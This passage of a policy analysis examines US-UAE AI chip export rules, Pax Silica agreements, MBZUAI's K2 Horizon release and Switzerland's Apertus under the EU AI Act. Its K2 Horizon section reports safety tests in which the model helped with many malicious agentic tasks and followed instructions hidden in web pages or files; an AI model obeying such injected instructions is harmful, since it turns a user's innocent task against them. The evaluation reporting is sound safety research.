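It is difficult to tell whether the framework is a treaty or a political declaration, because the text does not state whether it is binding. The governments "have agreed" and refer to "joint commitments", which sounds like an obligation, but the commitments are loose and the text has no procedure for disputes. The question has mattered little so far because the United States has carried out its side through its own export law. American officials can enforce that law against anyone who ships the chips, and can change it without asking whether the UAE has broken an international promise.

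### The first licences and the working group

The Biden administration had planned to sort countries into three tiers for chip exports, with the Gulf states in the middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop that system, but exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE.

Microsoft was the first company to get new export licences. It already had licences from the Biden years for the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment*. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved further exports under safeguards that Microsoft called "stringent", Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reports. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) puts these exports at the equivalent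 of another 60,400 A100s. The A100 is an old chip and each new chip does the work of several A100s, so the actual shipment would be well below 60,400 chips and far below 500,000.

These chips were for Microsoft's own data centres. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that Microsoft expected Emirati firms to get access later. Microsoft attributed the licences it had won earlier to its substantial work to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions. The American government was evidently willing to make an exporter wait until it met such conditions.

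A working group of officials from the two countries, presumably the one the framework called for, met on 26 March 2026. According to the State Department's account, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the United States promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". The two sides also agreed to hold more technical exchanges on export controls and foreign investment screening.

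The State Department acknowledged G42's progress on what it called a Regulated Technology Environment, a system, already in operation, through which G42 shows that it is keeping American chips secure. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, does not use the name but describes compliance systems that some Emirati companies built to satisfy earlier American authorisations. Those authorisations required physical security, cybersecurity and the prevention of diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to someone the United States has not approved. G42 and its American partners were also exploring an additional mechanism, a "common operating picture", which is military jargon for a display that gives everyone involved the same up-to-date information.

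The UAE has since proposed a similar system to the members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group that it joined in 2026. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* describes a platform that would show the location, control and authorised use of advanced American chips. "Authorised use" might in principle cover the kind of model someone trains, but in American export law it usually concerns who is using the chips and whether the purpose is military. Nothing on the public record suggests that G42's system or the proposed platform would examine a model before its release.

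For the chips, this is much closer to real verification than anything that followed Seoul. Officials from both governments meet to discuss compliance, a named company runs a system for demonstrating it, and future access depends on the result.

### The export rule of July 2026

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, met Vice President Vance and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce in Washington in early June 2026, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then changed the UAE's status under American export controls, in a rule that took effect on 10 July (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*).

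American export law sorts countries into groups. Until July the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict trade because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. The bureau moved it from both to group A:5, whose members can normally receive many sensitive goods under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. An exporter using it needs no individual licence, but has to meet conditions and keep records.

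For the UAE, the bureau restricted that exception to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8. It also restricted advanced AI chips, which still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on the list and approved for chips. This makes the UAE an unusual member of its group. Covington, another law firm, explains that the bureau does not currently enforce the licence requirement for the most advanced chips in most of the world. The bureau continued to enforce it for the UAE.

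| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Anyone else | No | No | Does not apply |

G42 and Core42 automatically lose their approval 270 days after the rule took effect, unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define this phrase. It might mean moving the headquarters or changing the ownership, and changing the ownership would be a considerable step for a firm so close to Abu Dhabi's rulers.

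Others can apply to join the list. The secretary of commerce consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and must decide within 30 days. For commercial applicants, the bureau considers American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record and ability to comply. The rule gives no criteria about the safety of AI models. MGX, an Emirati state-linked investment company, is not on the list, but it gets a promise that the bureau will look favourably on its licence applications.

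Being on the list does not remove the separate restrictions on particular end uses and end users, one of which concerns model training. According to Covington, an exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is the only condition in the public documents that depends on what a model is for. Because it applies to the customer and the purpose, it probably doesn't cover a developer that trains a general-purpose model for everyone, even though the Chinese army could use that model too.

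### Whether the two laboratories count as government

The list approves "government agencies" of the UAE, and its only examples are the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. It excludes state-owned corporations and government agencies' contractors and grantees. The rule does not define an agency or name either the Technology Innovation Institute or the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi and the UAE's other main developer of open models.

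The institute has the better claim. Its parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council, is part of Abu Dhabi's government, but both of the rule's examples are federal bodies. If "government agencies of the UAE" means only federal agencies, the council is not covered. If the phrase also includes agencies of the individual emirates, the council probably is covered, and the institute's status then depends on whether it is part of the council or a separate body funded by its grants.

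MBZUAI looks more like one of the excluded bodies. It is a university that receives public money, so it is easy to describe as a grantee. It might also be a contractor, because it does work for the federal government. MBZUAI (2026) mentions a partnership with a federal authority to train 80,000 federal employees in AI. The university could argue that a public university is itself an agency, but the text offers little support for this argument.

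The bureau's definition is meant to limit the number of places where American chips can end up, while the law of state responsibility is meant to stop governments from disowning what their organs do. Under that law, the research council's releases are probably the UAE's own acts. A laboratory whose model releases count as acts of the state could therefore still be treated as only a grantee when it orders hardware.

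Either laboratory could settle the matter by asking the bureau. It could also rent computing time from an approved company such as G42 or Microsoft, though the rule does not address whether such a customer is an "end user" who also needs approval. If the laboratories need their own approval, their applications would give American officials an obvious opportunity to ask what the laboratories plan to publish.

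### How much leverage the rule left

The United States arguably gave away its best means of influence with this rule. When an exporter needs a licence for each sale, officials can regularly attach conditions and ask whether the buyer met the previous ones. The bureau expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year for goods of all kinds. Government agencies and the eight American companies have approval without an end date. The UAE's investments in American data centres may proceed over many years, but the United States has already granted much of what it had to offer in return. Chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working if relations worsen, so a later change of policy would affect only new deliveries.

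The contrary view is that a list is a better instrument than many separate licences, because the bureau can remove a name from it. The bureau can act quickly, as it did with this rule, which was exempt from the usual requirements for public notice and comment and took effect four days before its formal publication. The bureau also kept the licence requirement for everyone else in the UAE when it could have let it lapse. G42's approval expires automatically in April 2027, so the company has less than a year to satisfy the Americans or change its nationality, and officials can enforce that deadline without taking any action. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a developer that wants to remain competitive will need new ones.

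The second view seems right about G42. The automatic expiry puts the burden on the company, and G42 has already shown that it will make expensive changes to keep its access. The view is less convincing for the government agencies. Removing them from the list would publicly insult a country that the United States calls a Major Defense Partner, and the bureau justifies the rule mostly by that relationship, citing cooperation against Iran, trade, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in America. A quarrel would also put at risk the business that several of the largest American technology companies have in the UAE. The United States could credibly threaten to cut off the agencies if the UAE were passing chips to China, but hardly over the publication of a language model.

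The laboratories may be the easiest to influence because they are probably not on the list. But this leverage is useful only if the American government wants something from them. The American demands on record concern Chinese suppliers, diversion, data-centre security and investment, and there is no public sign that American officials have ever asked an Emirati developer to test a model before publishing it.

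The United States may soon make similar arrangements with other countries. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template if other Gulf states or strategic partners get comparable treatment. The bureau's head told Congress in July that the administration no longer plans a general replacement for the three-tier system, which makes individual deals more likely.

### K2 Horizon

MBZUAI provided a test of the partnership less than two months after the rule took effect. On 3 September 2026 its Institute of Foundation Models, set up in May 2025, released K2 Horizon, a family of six language models. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch. The largest has 375 billion, more than twice as many as Falcon-180B. It uses only about 23 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which reduces the computing power needed to run it.

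The models are unusually open. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report by the institute's K2 Team, lists the final weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. The models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Express Tribune published Reuters' report of the launch as *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), but Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted the next day that the promised training data were still missing. The list in the technical report, which dates from November, indicates that MBZUAI has since supplied them.

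The largest model also performs well. In the K2 Team's comparison with four open-weight models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2 from China and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it came first or second on most tests of coding and of agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task. It beat GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, on one test of tool use. Its main weakness was expert-level science. It is much closer to the frontier than the Falcon models of the same year, but probably still too far behind the best closed models to count as a frontier model under the Seoul definition. MBZUAI was not among the pledge's original signatories anyway.

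MBZUAI trained all six on American chips. The technical report describes servers with eight Nvidia H200s each, the same configuration that the team used for an earlier model, K2-V2. The description does not give their location, and the institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. If the servers were in the UAE, someone would have needed an American licence to send them there before July 2026, and that licence may have had conditions. If they were in the United States, the controls on exports to the UAE would not have applied to the hardware.

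The team tested the models for safety and reports the results in detail. In the first set of tests, each model answered 16,458 prompts from 88 collections, and GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers. The largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests, but 0.760 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The smallest model scored 0.873 on plainly harmful requests. Four further tests dealt specifically with the UAE. In one of them, the largest model refused 99.5% of harmful requests about subjects such as Emirati government bodies and the royal family.

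The results were worse when the model acted as an agent. The team gave it 254 malicious tasks in isolated test environments, and it fully refused 47% of them, against 62% for GLM-5.2 and 58% for Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It gave usable help in about 42% of the tasks. When the team hid harmful instructions in a web page or file that the model came across during an innocent task, it fully refused one time in 40. The team concludes that the models should act as agents only under restrictions, with a human approving consequential actions. The team deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, and its advice is sensible, but anyone who downloads the weights is free to ignore it.

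Two gaps matter more for an open release. The team did not test whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it did not test for deception or "other frontier risks". Ministers, including the UAE's, had singled out roughly these dangers at Seoul. The model's weakness in expert science is some reassurance about weapons, but a test would be much more reliable.

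The chat tests also covered only attackers who type into an ordinary chat window. As with Falcon H1R, the refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of what the model would do once someone had trained the refusals out. A misuser may not need to do that with K2 Horizon, because the release includes checkpoints from early in training, before the model had learned much about refusing. MBZUAI had good reason to include them, since they are valuable to researchers who study how models develop.

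### What the partnership required before the release

The public documents did not require MBZUAI to do anything before it published K2 Horizon. The assurance agreement binds Microsoft and G42, and the university is not a party. The May 2025 framework covers data centres and investment. The working group discussed export controls, investment screening and G42's handling of chips. The July rule determines who may receive hardware, but does not make eligibility conditional on safety tests, advance notice to either government or withholding models above some level of capability. MBZUAI appears to have chosen its own tests and been free to skip them.

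The Emirati government probably did not object to the release. MBZUAI's announcement presents it as a national achievement that "cements the UAE's leadership" in frontier-grade systems, and mentions no safety tests. Eric Xing, the university's president, said that the most important technology of the time "should be built with the world, not kept from it". The research council had given similar reasons for releasing Falcon.

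American officials had more reason to take an interest. They had spent three years trying to keep advanced computing power in the UAE from benefiting China. Chinese laboratories can now download a model trained with a large amount of that kind of computing power, along with the data and code needed to reproduce it. This may not worry Washington much, because China's own open models are at least as good and American companies also publish weights. A future Emirati model that outperformed the Chinese ones would be a greater concern, and the current rules would allow its release too.

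Unpublished terms may exist. The White House's account of the 2025 deal includes promises that are missing from the framework's text, the assurance agreement is known mainly from what the companies have disclosed, and the conditions in individual export licences are usually confidential. Any of these could contain a clause about models, and officials could also have made an unwritten request to MBZUAI. If such a term applied to K2 Horizon, it allowed the publication of everything from the weights to the training data and did not require the reported tests to cover weapons-related risks. It would therefore have to be either very permissive or about something other than the risks of open weights.

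## Pax Silica and other US technology agreements

Since 2025, the United States has made technology agreements with many governments besides the UAE's. The largest is Pax Silica, under which a group of governments cooperates on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Several members fund their own open models, so a rule adopted by the group could affect many state-funded developers at once. Of the group's three main texts, the first barely mentions models, the second favours open ones, and the third defines sensitive technology so broadly that a government might cite it to argue against publishing a powerful model.

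### The Pax Silica Declaration

Seven countries, including South Korea and Singapore, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The UAE signed in January 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, the first day of the group's second summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories after that summit and notes that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August.

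The Declaration is political. Singapore's digital ministry called it non-binding two days after signing it (MDDI, 2025), and Tanner and colleagues also describe it as non-binding.

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, refers to AI models once. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on a list of technologies that includes software, "frontier foundation models", chips, mineral refining and energy. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products. The phrase invites governments and companies to work together on these models, but it sets no test or threshold for them and does not distinguish between published and unpublished weights. The signatories also call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security without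 explaining what makes a system trustworthy.

The agreements are a little clearer about which partners count as trusted. The signatories want suppliers "committed to fair market practices" and will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. But the agreements don't make that access depend on how carefully a government's laboratories release models.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a blunter version, perhaps an earlier draft. In it, the signatories want networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern" and object to "state-backed overcapacity". The signed text has neither phrase. Dropping "state-backed" may have suited some signatories, because the text still promises to protect private investment from "unfair dumping practices", and a company that sells a language model could use that phrase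 to describe a free, government-funded one. The clause is evidently about minerals and manufactured goods, though, and applying it to Falcon would be a stretch. Neither version sets a condition on releasing models.

### Why governments joined

The signatories' reasons were mostly economic. The European Commission says in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it wants resilient supplies of chips and new opportunities for European business, and argues that working with partners will help the EU become more technologically independent. MDDI hoped for opportunities for companies and investors. Its permanent secretary, Chng Kai Fong, added at the signing ceremony that AI should serve the public good.

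The UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, spoke of investments, shared projects and trust between the two countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The ministry lists G42, Core42, MGX and the telecoms regulator among his delegation to the June summit, but not the Technology Innovation Institute or MBZUAI. The delegation also included Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, whose office had helped write the 2024 position paper that praised Falcon's openness, so at least one Emirati official there knew and approved of his government giving models away.

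### The June 2026 statement and open models

At the June summit, 35 governments, including the UAE's, signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories intend to "advance innovation in trusted AI models", including both open and closed-source ones. They also want "a pro-growth regulatory environment" that allows companies and citizens to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". Testing here is something regulators should let developers do, whereas ministers at Seoul had treated it as a way to find out whether a model was dangerous.

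The passage on open models comes under the heading "Mobilizing Private Industry", which also covers venture capital and data centres. As at Seoul, the signatories do not consider that a government might develop the models. But their support for open models is not limited to privately developed ones, and an official in Abu Dhabi or Seoul could reasonably cite it to argue for a state laboratory's next release.

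Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said when he presented the statement that governments should look for opportunity in AI rather than approach it "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

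The June statement shows that governments can use agreements to encourage releases, although people who hope such agreements will make releases safer tend to expect calls for restraint. If Emirati officials had wanted the Technology Innovation Institute to withhold a dangerous model, they could have cited the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Officials who want to publish can now cite a newer text, which has more signatories and mentions open models by name. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can support open models in general and still hold back a particular one. But a ministry that proposed a mandatory test before release would have to explain how the test fitted with a pro-growth environment, and its opponents could say that the country had promised its allies something else.

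It is doubtful that the statement has encouraged anyone much. MBZUAI released K2 Horizon ten weeks later, but the university had published models before, and both it and the research council had their own reasons for openness. The statement is more likely to matter where a government is undecided about publishing models, or where officials are drafting a rule that would delay releases.

The same month, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, The National reports. Helberg did not answer questions about Anthropic, but said that Washington had carefully managed the release of its most advanced models to keep attackers from using them against "friends and partners". A State Department representative saw no conflict between American dominance in technology and protecting critical technology, and said Pax Silica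 was "built exactly on that understanding".

The American government thinks some models are too dangerous to offer to everyone, and it acted on this by issuing an order to an American company that hosted its own models. If it has the same worry about a partner's open model, it will need to raise the concern before the release, and the June statement provides no procedure for doing so.

### Whether sensitive technology includes model weights

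Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its purpose as preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

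This declaration is more relevant to restraint because the signatories agreed on what they should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that sensitive technologies are defined to include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities essential to the supply chains for "super intelligence", the State Department's new term for advanced AI. These include technologies that would give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they acquired them through theft, illicit transfer or other means.

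Unpublished weights fit this definition fairly well because they are arguably software and certainly valuable, and a thief can copy them. The signatories could therefore agree to guard the weights of their most advanced closed models, much as developers did in the Seoul pledge.

Published weights are a harder case. Downloading a file that its owner offers to everyone is neither theft nor an illicit transfer, but it does let a hostile actor acquire the model. One could argue that a government which lets its laboratory publish a model of real military value has handed over a sensitive technology and should have checked the model first. On this reading, the definition would set a rough condition for release, with significant military or intelligence advantage as the threshold.

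The governments probably did not intend this reading. According to Times of Oman, they called for stronger enforcement of *national* policies against undue access to sensitive technology. A government without a national policy on publishing weights has nothing to enforce, and the UAE has no known policy on this. Several of the signatories had also endorsed open models less than five months earlier.

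American policy towards China also suggests that Washington is unlikely to object to a model like K2 Horizon, at least until such a model is much closer to the frontier. In December 2025 the United States allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, the chip on which MBZUAI trained K2 Horizon, to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets the initiative as a sign that Washington cares more about its own lead at the frontier than about slowing its competitors.

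How the signatories treat model weights may depend on which officials discuss them. The signatories proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Model weights could come up in the pro-innovation group or the security group, which would probably view them differently.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no legal obligations like those of a treaty, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) finds that it leaves implementation and oversight open. The declaration came after K2 Horizon and the October Falcon models, so it cannot have influenced either.

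The only checks that Pax Silica's members have planned in any detail are on physical goods. G42's proposed system for tracking American chips would use continuous cryptographic records instead of periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News. The State Department is offering up to $50 million for a platform to verify cargo, starting with Panama's ports. It also intends to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Model weights don't pass through ports, so none of these measures would delay a model's release.

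In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but grants that it has had few tangible results. He notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. He thinks it will need real projects and investments to stay relevant. Such projects and investments would also give the US government more to withhold from a partner if it ever wanted to make a request about AI models.

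### The 2025 agreements and the safety institutes

Some of the agreements that the United States made with individual governments in 2025 include cooperation on testing AI models. The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the UK in September and separate ones with Japan and South Korea in October. All three are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other technologies, such as quantum computing. Under each, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to work with the partner's AI safety institute on measurement methods, standards, and understanding what the most advanced models can do.

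| Partner | Cooperation between safety institutes | Testing required before a release | State-funded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | No | No specific provision known |
| Japan | Yes | No | No specific provision known |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No specific provision known |
| Saudi Arabia | None known | None known | No specific provision known |

Saudi Arabia's agreement, the Strategic AI Partnership of November 2025, resembles the Emirati one. It mainly covers chips, data centres and investment, although the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI developer, Humain.

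The three deals with safety institutes are also useful because two institutes that agree on how to measure a dangerous capability could later agree to test a particular model, and a government could then make its own laboratory wait for the result. South Korea is the most interesting case because it has both an institute that works with the Americans and a national programme to build open models, although the deal does not connect the two.

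CAISI's agreements to test models before release are with American companies. Tanner and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which agreed in May 2026. A presidential order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence and, as Tanner and colleagues note, does not directly mention testing. The scheme still gives officials advance notice of important releases. No American agreement with another government is known to provide such notice for a partner's state-funded models.

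### China's objection

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and saying that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that AI depends on open-source collaboration among programmers everywhere, on factories in many countries and on varied markets. It says that cutting China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of customers, and that American export controls have helped China's own chipmakers.

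The argument about cost is serious for chips and minerals. The appeal to open source is weaker, because the June signatories support open models too. They want *trusted* models, and although they do not define the word, many of them would probably not apply it to a Chinese model. Chinese developers publish the best open models, so a government that wants a trusted alternative has a reason to fund one and give it away. Bean worries that countries without enough support from the American side may choose "less secure AI options". Rivalry with China may therefore lead governments to fund more open models and to hurry their release, since a late model will win few users from its Chinese competitors.

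China is building its own group. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues, and a Chinese action plan announced at the same conference in July 2026 covers both "open ecosystems" and security governance. Governments can join both the US and Chinese groups, and each supports open models. Science and Technology Daily cites an American think tank's finding that many middle powers are joining everything.

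## Switzerland's Apertus and the models funded by the European Union

The American agreements left developers free to publish what they liked. European developers are also subject to a binding law, the European Union's AI Act, which applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including public bodies and foreign suppliers. Switzerland is not an EU member, and its government joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement but not the leaders' Declaration. Its public model, Apertus, is therefore a useful test of which of these texts a state-funded developer takes into account.

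### What Switzerland paid for

The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus on 2 September 2025. Most of the public contribution was computing time. Swisscom, the project's telecoms partner, reports that CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and related models (Swisscom, 2025). A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The ETH Board, which oversees the two institutes, also contributed.

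Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), describes training on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Like MBZUAI with K2 Horizon, the Swiss team published much more than the weights. It also released checkpoints from earlier in training, the code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, and the evaluation software.

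ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It is licensed under Apache 2.0 and can also process images and audio. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Imanol Schlag, one of the three project leads, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Apertus would therefore have fallen outside the Seoul pledge's definition of a frontier model, even if its developers had signed.

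### How the team tested Apertus

The Swiss team did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, because anyone can train the refusals out of an open model. It left that job to whoever deploys the model and relied more on the training data, from which it removed toxic text, personal information and material whose owners had opted out. This is sensible up to a point, because it is hard to make a model reproduce what it never learned. But none of these filters was designed to remove knowledge of weapons or hacking.

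The larger Apertus model scored 31.9 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on which a lower score is better. Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, scored 38.8, while EuroLLM-22B, another European open model, scored 8.0. Apertus did better on plain requests with no jailbreak, scoring 10.3.

Team members also tested the models by hand for dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives, for medical disinformation, and for help with propaganda in languages that few safety tests cover. They saw room for improvement but found nothing that would have "warranted the delay of the model release".

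That remark implies a kind of release condition, since some test results would have made the team wait. MBZUAI, by contrast, did not test K2 Horizon for weapons risks. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues report no threshold, and they tested the models as released, without first training them to stop refusing requests. The team made the judgement itself, and there is no public sign that the Swiss government or any other outside body had to approve the release.

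### The law that the project cites

Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite the AI Act in the introduction and conclusion of their report as a reason for how they chose their data. Neither Seoul text appears in those sections or in the discussion of safety. The launch press release, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS's *Apertus* (2025), refers to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the Act's transparency duties. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertises the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements".

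To help it comply with the Act, the Apertus team checked which websites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. It removed those sites' pages from its older data too, going back to 2013. The team also used a training method called Goldfish loss, which leaves out about one token in 50 when scoring the model's predictions. Because the model never learns to predict those tokens, it has trouble reproducing long passages word for word, which lowers the risk of copyright infringement.

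A public university might have done all this anyway, out of respect for authors or to distinguish its model from commercial ones, but the paperwork is harder to explain without the Act. For version 1.5, the project completed the Commission's template for describing training data, published as the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). It lists 14 July 2026 as the date the project placed the model on the EU market. In *Updates from Providers!* (2026), AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades these summaries, called the project's work "a role model" for implementing the Act. At that point, nobody could yet fine the project for falling short.

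### What the Act requires of open models

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, well above that threshold.

The Act sets a second, much higher threshold for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. An open-source developer's duties depend mostly on whether its model is classified as having systemic risk.

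| Duty of the developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators and inform companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Waived | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
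| Notify the Commission | Not required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the waivers, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that leaves users free to use, change and pass on the model. Custom licences that restrict use, which some developers write, may not qualify. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* confirms that the data summary is compulsory even for open-source models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that open models with systemic risk get no exemption from the safety duties.

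Apertus used about two-thirds of the computing that triggers the Act's presumption of systemic risk, so the Act did not require the Swiss team to run any safety tests. The team's manual checks for weapons risks were voluntary. A release condition would concern what the model can do, whereas the law that influenced Apertus most concerned what went into it.

### Developers outside the EU

A foreign developer comes under these rules when it places a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, and it covers models that a developer gives away. In these respects the Act is clearer than the Seoul texts, which do not mention government-owned developers. A university could still argue that it is exempt, because the Act defines supply as happening "in the course of a commercial activity" and publishing a free model is research. The Swiss project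 did not take that position in its summary, but it left the field for an EU representative blank, probably because of the waiver for open-source models.

Chinese companies have also begun to comply. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, written in August 2026, found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and the number of summaries from all countries had roughly doubled to 80. Their quality varies widely. The first Apertus summary got an A for transparency and DeepSeek's got a D+. Poland's digital ministry, which publishes a national model called PLLuM, got a B+.

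Neither Falcon nor K2 Horizon is on AIAL's list of published summaries or its list of missing ones. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, so the models' absence from it doesn't show that they are exempt. MBZUAI made K2 Horizon available to everyone, including Europeans, after the duties took effect, and training a model of that size almost certainly took more than 10²³ operations. If the release counts as commercial, the Act requires the university to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act would then require more of MBZUAI than any public term of the UAE's partnership with the United States does, though it still wouldn't require tests for dangerous capabilities.

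### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The main powers are to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a university that sells no AI, the relevant limit is €15 million. National authorities have been slow to prepare for their own parts of the Act. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point by March. This delay matters less for general-purpose models, because the AI Office supervises them itself.

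The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office is still small, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Several organisations and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

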